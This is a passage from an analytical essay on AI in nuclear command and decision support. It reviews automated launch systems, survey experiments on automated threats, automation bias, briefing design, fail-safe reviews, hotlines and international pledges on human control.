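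Hoffman's book suggests how these accounts could fit together. He writes that the Soviets considered a fully automatic system, rejected it, and built one in which officers in a deep bunker made the final decision. The 1984 test fits this version, since it showed that the rockets could relay an order but not that sensors alone could trigger one. Yarynich told Thompson, "I cannot say if I would push the button," and he was unsure what an officer in that bunker would do with a checklist in front of him and his country apparently destroyed.

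The officers matter most if the sensors and the communications link can fail together. Suppose that, while the system is on, the sensors falsely report an explosion on 1 day in 1,000 and the link to the leadership fails on 1 day in 100. If the failures are independent, both happen on 1 day in 100,000. If whatever causes the false report also cuts the link half the time, both happen on 1 day in 2,000, which is 50 times as often. Leaders would switch the system on in a crisis, when sabotage or conventional bombing could cause both failures.

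The United States addressed the same fear by delegating authority to people. Blair wrote that, from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, American commanders had authority to order retaliation if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. This also gave a president some reason to wait, though it required trusting more officers with that power.

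### Do automated threats work better?

Perimeter was built to retaliate, but a government could also use automation to make a threat more believable. A threat to start a nuclear war is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal, but that would not stop a computer. *Delegating Destruction* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2026) tested this idea on the British public and members of Parliament.

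The scenario is set in 2030. Russia has invaded Estonia, and Vladimir Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at Britain or other European countries at the first sign that NATO is using missiles or strike aircraft against his forces there. In one version, Putin keeps control of the decision. In the other, an AI system launches automatically if Russian warning systems detect NATO missiles or aircraft. In both versions, British and American intelligence have confirmed the order.

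| | Public, September 2023 | Public, February 2024 | Members of Parliament, October 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample | 800 | About 1,060 | 117 |
| Design | Each person read one version | Each person read one version, with less emphasis on who decides | Each member read both versions, in random order |
| Did automation make nuclear use seem more likely if NATO intervened? | Yes, by 12.3 percentage points | Yes | No, about 39 percent either way |
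| Did automation reduce support for intervening? | Yes | Not significantly | Yes, by about 9 points |

In the 2023 survey, 20 percent of people strongly opposed intervening when the threat was automated, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control. Even so, between 42 and 47 percent supported intervention. Automation did not significantly change how threatening Russia seemed or people's views on military spending and nuclear disarmament.

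The result for members of Parliament is odd, because they became more willing to back down without finding the threat more credible. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the members may have been less certain of their estimates, or may have thought it easier to justify backing down to a machine. The 9-point effect is also a net change of only about ten people in a sample of 117. Members read both versions, which may have encouraged some to answer them differently, although earlier research supports this kind of design.

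All three surveys also assumed that the machine was on, though proving this is the hardest part of making such a threat. In *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) acknowledge that outsiders could hardly verify the claim and that governments would have a reason to bluff. They call the effects "meaningful but modest". The experiments show that some people respond to an automated threat once they accept that it is real.

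In the 2023 survey, automation also added more than 13 points to the perceived chance of an accidental Russian launch if NATO stayed out. Schwartz and Horowitz think this fear might encourage a country to back down. It could also do the opposite, because a threat restrains an enemy only if giving in looks safe. A government that expects an automated launch even if it backs down may start to see the attack as inevitable. Nobody asked the respondents whether they would favour a pre-emptive strike, so the surveys can't show which effect would be stronger.

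### The case for giving decision support equal priority

Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026), in *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, argue that AI decision support raises challenges "equally urgent" to those of autonomous weapons. They reason that a person approves an attack partly to catch the machine's failures, so human control is meaningful only if that person has the time and information to do so. This is hard to dispute, because an officer who approves whatever appears on a screen adds no protection against those failures.

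They then argue that nobody can predict exactly when the software will fail. A high accuracy score describes average performance, but a president needs to know whether the software is wrong about the current alarm. Machine-learning systems also make some mistakes that people would easily avoid, often for reasons that nobody can trace. Messmer (2025), in *What happens if AI goes nuclear?*, an article for the British research institute Chatham House, adds that there is little data from nuclear crises to train such systems on. Older technology also failed unpredictably, as the 46-cent chip did in 1980, but the argument holds as long as AI sometimes fails, even if it fails no more often than older technology.

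The next premise is that checking takes time. If software shortened the assessment of a missile alarm by three minutes but officers needed four more minutes to check its result, the president would lose a minute. This is the weakest premise because officers already check alarms, so AI would have to make checking slower than it is now. That is plausible for an opaque merged display but less so for an alert that an officer can compare directly with radar. Messmer thinks AI in early warning could instead give leaders more time.

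Amoroso and colleagues also argue that hurried people will skip the checks, partly because of automation bias. Their main evidence is press reporting on Israel's use of targeting software in Gaza. Anonymous sources said that one system had raised the number of targets from 50 a year to 100 a day, and that staff felt judged by how many they produced. One source described spending about 20 seconds on each person marked by a second system, mainly to confirm that the target was male. That system reportedly made errors in about 10 percent of cases. If these accounts are accurate, they show how human review can become a formality in a high-volume process, though this applies less directly to a single nuclear decision.

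Amoroso and colleagues conclude that a person can be present without exercising control, which they call a "procedural façade of control". They therefore extend a standard that the International Committee of the Red Cross proposed for autonomous weapons in 2021. Under their version, decision-makers must be able to check what the software has inferred, judge its recommendations and reject them.

This is a good argument for applying similar standards to both technologies, but it does not show that they are equally likely to cause a nuclear war or compare decision support with automated launch. The claim that decision support deserves more concern also depends on states using it more widely. Messmer argues that they do, writing that military AI consists mainly of decision-support systems while fully autonomous lethal weapons remain "a relatively remote possibility". The claim about decision-support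 systems is well supported. Whether fully autonomous weapons are still remote depends on how they are defined, since Israel's Harpy drone, which dates from the 1990s, can search for enemy radars and dive into them without a further order.

### Replies to the argument

AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* (2026) argues that no political leader would let a machine make the most important decision of their life or blindly follow its advice. It notes that leaders would not let AI choose even a Supreme Court nominee, and that only 3 percent of Americans think people should trust information from AI almost all the time. American law also calls for keeping a human in the loop for nuclear decisions. A study of more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests from China's armed forces found none for nuclear decisions, though the most sensitive projects might never appear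 in published requests.

These points count strongly against automated launch, at least in peacetime. They are weaker against decision support, because software can mislead a leader who does not defer to it. A president who distrusts AI may still believe a briefing that software has shaped. The article itself warns that AI could lead overconfident humans to miscalculate.

It also argues that armed forces have little need of AI for nuclear war, because AI helps find targets that are hard to pick out from changing surroundings, whereas nuclear weapons are for large targets that planners have usually chosen in advance. But mobile launchers and submarines are hard to find, and they are the targets an attacker would most need to locate before a disarming strike.

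Another reply is that human review catches errors, and autonomous weapons remove that review. Suppose software makes ten wrong recommendations. If a reviewer catches nine, only one gets through, whereas an autonomous weapon using the same software would act on all ten. This gives decision support a large advantage, but if the reviewer has only seconds and catches one error, nine get through and the advantage nearly disappears. The Cold War alarms are evidence that review can work, since officers caught the serious ones in time, but the reports from Gaza suggest that it can become much less effective when commanders reward speed.

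Autonomous weapons remove a check before a conventional attack, but leaders would still have to choose to escalate before any nuclear weapons were used. Schwartz and Horowitz regard automated launch as much riskier than automated drones because nuclear weapons are far more destructive. They accept greater autonomy in drones, with safeguards, but advise NATO countries never to automate nuclear launch.

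AI Frontiers would rank hypersonic gliding missiles above all these concerns. It argues that their AI-enabled guidance lets them manoeuvre around sensors and could cut a leader's decision time to less than ten minutes. That seems overstated for a country with good infrared satellites, which could still detect the launch. The missiles would mainly delay radar confirmation.

### Why nobody can rank the risks yet

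Ranking these technologies by risk would require four estimates for each: how often governments rely on it in a crisis, how often it fails there, how often people miss the failure, and how often a missed failure leads to nuclear use. Small differences in these estimates could change the order. Suppose governments use decision support in 20 nuclear crises over a decade, with a 1 in 2,000 chance each time that an error leads to nuclear use. The total risk is about 1 percent. An automated launch system that a government switches on in only two crises, with a 1 in 200 chance each time, carries the same risk. Halving the missed errors in decision support would make automated launch twice as dangerous as decision support. If a second country also copied Perimeter, automated launch could be four times as dangerous.

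Armed forces could collect some of the missing evidence by recording how often software produced a serious false alert, how long it took someone to notice, and what revealed the mistake. They could keep similar records of autonomous vehicles that attacked the wrong target or came close to a clash. For automated launch, engineers could also test whether a single event could both trigger the sensors and cut the communications link.

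Researchers could also run experiments that give officials different versions of the same crisis. One version would include a mistaken AI forecast, another an unplanned clash between autonomous vehicles, and a third an enemy's announcement that it has automated its launch system. The officials would estimate the chance of an attack and say how long they would wait. The results would show which version creates the most pressure to act, but not how often each situation would arise.

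The last estimate is the hardest because no country has used nuclear weapons through any of these routes, and many of the failures that came closest to causing nuclear use are secret. Schwartz and Horowitz cite a survey of 85 experts, a large majority of whom thought that technologies such as AI raise the risk of inadvertent nuclear escalation. The survey supports concern about emerging technology in general but gives little help in ranking particular uses of it.

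The routes can also overlap. Suppose two autonomous vehicles clash, and a president concludes from an AI assistant's analysis that the clash was deliberate and orders a nuclear strike. Both technologies have then contributed to the war. Attributing it to only one would understate the danger of the other, while counting it under both would overstate the total risk. A useful estimate would measure how much the chance of war would fall if each technology were removed in turn, but no public study has done this.

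## Designs and rules that could give leaders more time

Most proposals for keeping AI safe around nuclear weapons concern who may order a launch. They would not help a president who wrongly believes that missiles will arrive tonight. Helping that president would require changing what the president reads, how advisers check it, or how much the country would lose by waiting.

### What a briefing should contain

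A briefing that gives a probability should state the period it covers in the same sentence, because readers easily mistake the risk over four days for the risk tonight. It should also give a range and the base rate, which is how often similar signs have led to an attack before. If the forecast assumes that the government's own policy stays the same, the briefing should say so, or a leader may think the attack will come whatever he does. It should also present rival explanations on the same page as the favoured one.

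The European Leadership Network's workshop offers some support for printing all this in advance. Pogrebna and Paul report that few groups could identify a moment when users would stop to ask what a model assumed, what its data lacked or how anyone would detect an error. If hurried people don't ask these questions, they need the answers in front of them already.

Countdowns are justified only when they show the time left before a real event, such as the landing of a tracked warhead. A countdown of the hours left in a three-day forecast does not meet this test, because an analyst chose the three-day period and nothing has to happen when it ends.

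Even better-presented forecasts could mislead leaders. Workshop participants thought that graphs, sliders and confidence intervals made the software's output look credible even when its logic was hidden, so a range of "5 to 30 percent" might look like a measurement when it was a guess. Johnson (2026) suggests in *Foxes And Hedgehogs In Human-Machine Nuclear Decision-Making* that flexible leaders who think in probabilities will treat the same machine advice very differently from leaders committed to a doctrine. A leader who already expects war may remember only the upper end of that range.

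### Two weights for each explanation

In 1984 American intelligence agencies twice concluded that Soviet leaders did not perceive "a genuine danger of imminent conflict". Six years later, the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board objected mainly to how the analysts had presented that conclusion. It said they had given a single strong judgement and explained away the facts that did not fit.

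The board wanted the most important estimates to set out every major explanation of the evidence. For 1984 it listed three:

1. Soviet thinking had not changed, and Moscow was using propaganda and deception to slow the American military build-up and divide the United States from its allies.
2. Kremlin factions were exaggerating the American threat, to gain power or to deflect blame for the poor economy.
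3. Soviet leaders really believed that the United States was seeking superiority, possibly in order to strike first.

Analysts would then give each explanation two weights, one for the probability that it is correct and one for the risk to the United States of wrongly rejecting it.

Suppose analysts in 1984 had given the three explanations probabilities of 50, 35 and 15 percent. Suppose also that wrongly dismissing either of the first two would have done 1 unit of harm, while wrongly dismissing the third, a real Soviet fear, and continuing alarming exercises would have done 20. The third explanation, though the least likely, would then account for nearly four-fifths of the expected harm.

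In that case the method favours restraint, because the neglected possibility was that the other side was afraid. When the frightening possibility is an attack, the same method could push leaders towards pre-emption. Workshop participants described pressure to act "just in case". Analysts who feel that pressure might give heavy weight to the mistake of dismissing a real attack and forget to weigh the mistake of believing in a false one.

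The remedy is to fill in every row. This table uses the losses from the earlier example, 80 for striking first and 100 for being struck first, and assumes that leaders will strike if they believe an attack is coming.

| Explanation for missile brigades leaving their bases | Probability | Loss from wrongly rejecting it | Probability × loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annual exercise | 70% | 80, from starting a war | 56 |
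| Warning meant to deter | 15% | 80, from starting a war | 12 |
| Preparation for an attack | 15% | 20, the extra loss from being struck first | 3 |

Ruling out the two peaceful explanations is far more dangerous here than ruling out an attack. But a 15 percent chance of attack could easily justify precautions such as moving the vice-president out of the capital, which would do little harm if the brigades turned out to be on exercise.

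The board's evidence for its method was one episode judged in hindsight, and the weights can be no better than the judgment of the people who choose them. The board itself doubted that any simple organisational change would correct the problem, and thought estimates would improve only if policymakers insisted on better ones.

### One briefing line, rewritten

Suppose a screen in a crisis room shows this:

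> Missile brigades deploying. Attack likely within 72 hours. Time left to act: 71 hours.

A version that follows these standards might read:

> We put the chance of a missile attack in the next 72 hours at about 15 percent (range 5 to 30) if we leave our forces where they are. The same brigades have deployed in each of the past nine autumns, always for an exercise. This is probably another exercise (70 percent) but could be a warning to us (15 percent). If we strike and either of those is right, we will have started a nuclear war. If we wait and an attack comes, we expect to lose most of our silo missiles but none of the submarines at sea. Warheads leaving the depots would point to an attack. A satellite will pass over the depots at 06:00, and we know of no option we would lose by waiting until then.

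The horizon and the base rate make the attack look less imminent. The remark about the country's own forces leaves open the possibility of avoiding the attack. The last sentence gives the time when the next useful evidence is expected, instead of an invented deadline.

That sentence has to be true, however. Good presentation can correct a mistaken belief that the chance to strike will soon pass, but it can't remove a real deadline. If the enemy's launchers really will disperse at dawn, an honest briefer must mention it, and the pressure to strike will rise.

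The new version also takes about 45 seconds to read aloud, longer than the whole briefing a president might get in a missile alarm. Officers could prepare a shorter version for that case: "Satellites report five missiles. Radar can't confirm or rule them out for another four minutes."

### Checklists, pauses and outside analysts

McDermott (2026) recommends checklists that govern how leaders decide without dictating the decision. Before authorising a launch, a leader would have to answer questions such as "What are your critical values?", having already practised with advisers. She thinks AI could simulate crises for training. For beliefs about time, it would be more useful to ask what the country would lose by waiting for the next report.

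Her evidence comes from medicine, and it is weaker than she suggests. She writes that checklists in hospitals saved more than 100,000 lives a year, but the article she cites is about a campaign in which American hospitals adopted six changes in care, including rapid-response teams. Studies of surgical checklists give mixed results. In a 2009 trial in eight cities worldwide, the death rate after surgery fell from 1.5 to 0.8 percent when teams began using one. A 2014 study of 101 Ontario hospitals found almost no change after the province required surgical checklists. Staff may have ticked the boxes without having the conversations the checklist was meant to prompt, and a nuclear checklist could become a similar formality over decades of drills.

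Aviation checklists offer a partial safeguard. Pilots adopted them after a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked. In many cockpits, one pilot now reads each item aloud and the other has to answer. In a nuclear conference, somebody other than the commander recommending a strike could read the questions. That would matter most when the commander is the only adviser on the line, which Blair reports has happened.

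In a missile alarm, a pause is useful only if it brings new evidence or lets someone check the existing evidence. Even a checklist of four questions, at 20 seconds each, would use 80 seconds of the president's two or three minutes. In a slower crisis, delay can help by itself. At a February 2026 roundtable described in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), one panellist argued that slow human diplomacy makes governments more restrained, and participants worried that AI would remove this delay.

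Outside analysts could question an estimate before the group settles on it. Workshop participants found that people who spoke confidently tended to gain authority, and that reopening a provisional consensus was socially difficult. An independent analyst should therefore write down an estimate before seeing the software's figure or hearing the discussion.

Independent review does not have an especially encouraging record. After the surprise attack of 1973, Israeli military intelligence set up a unit to argue against the prevailing view, but Hamas still surprised Israel in October 2023. Team B, an outside panel, made the American "window of vulnerability" look more dangerous than it was. The board that proposed the two weights wanted the same analysts to take several explanations seriously. It didn't want competing teams, because institutional rivals try to outdo each other.

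### Fail-safe reviews

Fail-safe reviews are independent, periodic examinations of whether a country's nuclear systems are safe from accidental, mistaken or unauthorised use. The United States completed one in 1992, led by former UN ambassador Jeane Kirkpatrick. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *AI Is Moving Into Nuclear Weapons Systems. Fail-Safe Reviews Are Critical* calls for a new generation of reviews in every nuclear-armed state. Its author, Isabelle Williams, argues that AI undermines assumptions behind earlier reviews, such as that engineers can adequately test a system and that it will then behave largely as designed.

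A review could catch errors that might distort leaders' judgment of whether an attack is imminent before a crisis exposes them. Reviewers might feed a false forecast into an exercise and measure how long staff take to trace it, or check that a display combining data from several sensors still lets officers see each sensor's data separately. The Federation of American Scientists similarly proposes testing how people and AI perform as a team and setting up a system for reporting incidents.

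Reviews have two limitations. Software changes quickly, so a review every five years would examine only one in ten versions of a model that its maker replaces twice a year. Reviewers may also miss relevant software, such as a language model that summarises ordinary intelligence reports. It might never be listed as a nuclear system, even though its summaries reach the president in a nuclear crisis.

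### Crisis hotlines

Hotlines correct a different error, in which one government misreads another's movements. During the Cuban missile crisis, messages between Kennedy and Khrushchev took hours to arrive, and the two countries opened a direct link the following year. In June 1967, after Israeli forces attacked the American ship *Liberty*, President Lyndon Johnson used the link to tell Moscow that American carrier aircraft were flying to the ship's aid. This gave Soviet officers who saw the aircraft heading towards the war zone an explanation other than an attack.

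But a government planning an attack would also claim to be holding an exercise. Suppose it would send a reassuring message 80 percent of the time, and an innocent government 95 percent of the time. The message should then lower a 15 percent estimate of attack only to about 13 percent. If the other government also halts its brigades, which an attacker might do 10 percent of the time and an innocent government 60 percent, the estimate should fall to about 2.5 percent. Hotlines therefore work best when leaders use them to arrange actions that the other side can see.

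A hotline also helps only if the other side answers. In February 2023, after the United States shot down a Chinese balloon, China's defence minister declined a call from his American counterpart. Newer proposals, such as the Institute for Security and Technology's CATALINK, aim for a link that would keep working in a crisis, but they would not solve this problem.

### Forces that can wait

The most direct way to give a president more time is to stop planning to launch missiles before enemy warheads land. In *Asserting Human Control to Reduce the Dangers of AI and Nuclear War* (Kimball, 2026), the head of the Arms Control Association calls on nuclear-armed states to move away from prompt retaliation. For the United States, this would remove the deadline at about minute 17 of Blair's timeline, and with it the belief that time to use the silo missiles is running out.

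The main objection to delay, that it would lose forces and weaken deterrence, is not a strong one for the United States. A president who waited for proof could lose up to 400 silo missiles, and an enemy who expected that might be more tempted to attack. But each of those missiles carries one warhead, so an attacker firing two warheads at each silo would use 800 to destroy 400. American submarines carry roughly 1,000 more warheads, many of them at sea and out of reach.

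Other countries would risk more by waiting. Russia keeps many warheads on each of its large silo missiles and sends fewer submarines to sea, while North Korea can't be confident that much of its force would survive an attack. If such a government waited, it would be relying on the attacker's mistakes to preserve its deterrent. China may be moving away from waiting, since the Pentagon has reported for several years that China is developing the ability to launch on warning.

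Some measures meant to give leaders more time could create a new reason to act early. If two rivals separated warheads from missiles, and refitting them took a day, either could gain a day's advantage by starting first in a crisis. A government could avoid this by keeping its missiles ready but dropping the assumption that it must fire them early. This would ease the pressure on its own leaders but do little to reassure an enemy, who couldn't verify the change of plan.

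### Rules about launch, and the gap around advice

On 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need to maintain "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Brookings' *How unchecked AI could trigger a nuclear war* reports that five years of unofficial talks laid the groundwork for this agreement. Messmer suggests extending it to all nuclear-armed states, with leaders making separate declarations if a joint one is too difficult.

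Similarly, US legislation from 2024 makes it national policy, according to Kimball, that AI must not weaken the requirement for "positive human actions" to carry out the president's decisions. This requirement applies after the president has decided, so it doesn't protect the president from a misleading forecast beforehand.

A 2022 statement by Britain, France and the United States comes closer to covering advice. The three governments promised human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions to use nuclear weapons. The American report to the 2026 review conference of the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty repeats the promise. But an officer who merely forwards a machine's summary is involved in informing the decision, so a government could keep this promise without setting any standard for the summary.

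The broadest text is the UN General Assembly's *Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a resolution adopted on 1 December. The Assembly demanded human control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI, and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ensuring that such systems will not start decisions on nuclear use by themselves. The preamble expresses concern about "induced distortions in decision-making environments and shortened action and response windows", which describes the danger to leaders' beliefs quite well, but the operative paragraphs contain no rule about distortions or timing.

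The Assembly's disarmament committee had approved the draft on 6 November by 115 votes to 8, with 44 abstentions, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. The full Assembly adopted it by 118 votes to 9, again with 44 abstentions. The United Nations record lists Britain, France, Israel, North Korea, Russia and the United States among the opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) notes that every nuclear-armed state opposed the resolution or abstained, so China, India and Pakistan must have abstained. Britain and France opposed it even though it quotes their own policy on human control. The resolution doesn't bind governments, but it put the subject on the agenda of the Assembly session that opened in September 2026.

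| Rule or pledge | What it requires for launch | What it requires for advice |
|---|---|---|
| British, French and American statement, 2022 | Human control and involvement | Human involvement, with no standard for the information |
| US legislation, 2024 | Human action to carry out the president's decision | Nothing specific |
| US-China statement, 2024 | Human control over the decision | Nothing specific |
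| UN resolution, 2025 (not binding) | No decision on nuclear use started by the system alone | General human oversight of command systems |
| Russian report to the treaty conference, 2026 | A "decisive role" for human judgement | Nothing specific |

AI is already spreading in nuclear decision support, the area with the fewest rules. Kimball quotes Admiral Correll telling Congress in March 2026 that AI and machine learning are "now integral" to STRATCOM's mission, where they help interpret large streams of data. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* argues that preventing AI from controlling the weapons does little to stop unintended launches that begin with AI altering human decisions.

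Some of Kimball's proposals would narrow the gap. He wants "firebreaks", including a physical separation between warning algorithms and launch systems. This would stop a false alarm from firing a missile automatically, but the president would still see the alarm. His proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets would do more, since it would affect the options the president is given. In his September editorial, Kimball also asks for independent audits and regular reports by military officials.

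Checking another country's compliance would be very hard. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, note that inspectors under a 1987 treaty could measure neutrons to tell a banned Soviet missile from a permitted one that looked the same. No instrument can show whether software wrote a paragraph in a president's briefing. Rules about advice will therefore depend mostly on each government auditing itself, perhaps while exchanging information with its rivals. Governments have a reason to audit themselves even without a treaty, because a misleading forecast endangers the country that believes it.

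### Could AI help leaders find a way out?

Marcus Holmes and Nicholas Wheeler argue in the *Australian Journal of International Affairs* that AI could also make a nuclear crisis safer, and they propose using it to complement human judgement. According to Scimex's summary, *Could AI help us navigate a nuclear missile crisis?*, AI can offer an unemotional view, analyse more data and help leaders work out an adversary's possible motives. It can't feel fear or trust, so people should keep control of the decision.

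This would mainly counter the belief that war is inevitable. A leader who thinks the enemy wants war will see no point in making an offer, but one who thinks the enemy may be frightened or looking for a way to save face can try one. During the Cuban missile crisis, Llewellyn Thompson, a former ambassador to Moscow who knew Khrushchev personally, suggested to Kennedy that Khrushchev might withdraw the missiles if he could claim to have saved Cuba from invasion. Few leaders have such an adviser, but software might at least raise the possibility that the enemy does not want war.

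Software might also raise the possibility that an adversary's conciliatory signal is genuine more easily than a junior official could, because it can list that possibility every time without risking a career. Before the simulation in the European workshop began, many participants already assumed that any such signal would be a trick. They thought that shared memories of past deception might outweigh one person's question about whether the gesture was genuine.

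Some people who put deterrence first also support the idea. Writing for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Peters (2026) opposes reducing the human role in launch decisions but wants the Pentagon to use language models to understand how a crisis could escalate (*AI Can Play a Limited but Crucial Role With Nuclear Weapons*).

The proposal has weak points. Thompson had spent years observing Khrushchev, whereas a language model's information about an adversary comes mostly from texts, some of which the adversary wrote to mislead. The more frequent nuclear recommendations for North Korea in Jensen and colleagues' benchmark suggest that models may also stereotype. Reassurance can also be wrong, and one workshop participant warned that a low machine estimate of the risk of war could tempt leaders into bolder moves.

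A reasonable compromise would be to have the software list possible motives and offers without assigning them probabilities. Diplomats could then test the most promising one by making a small offer and watching how the other side responds.
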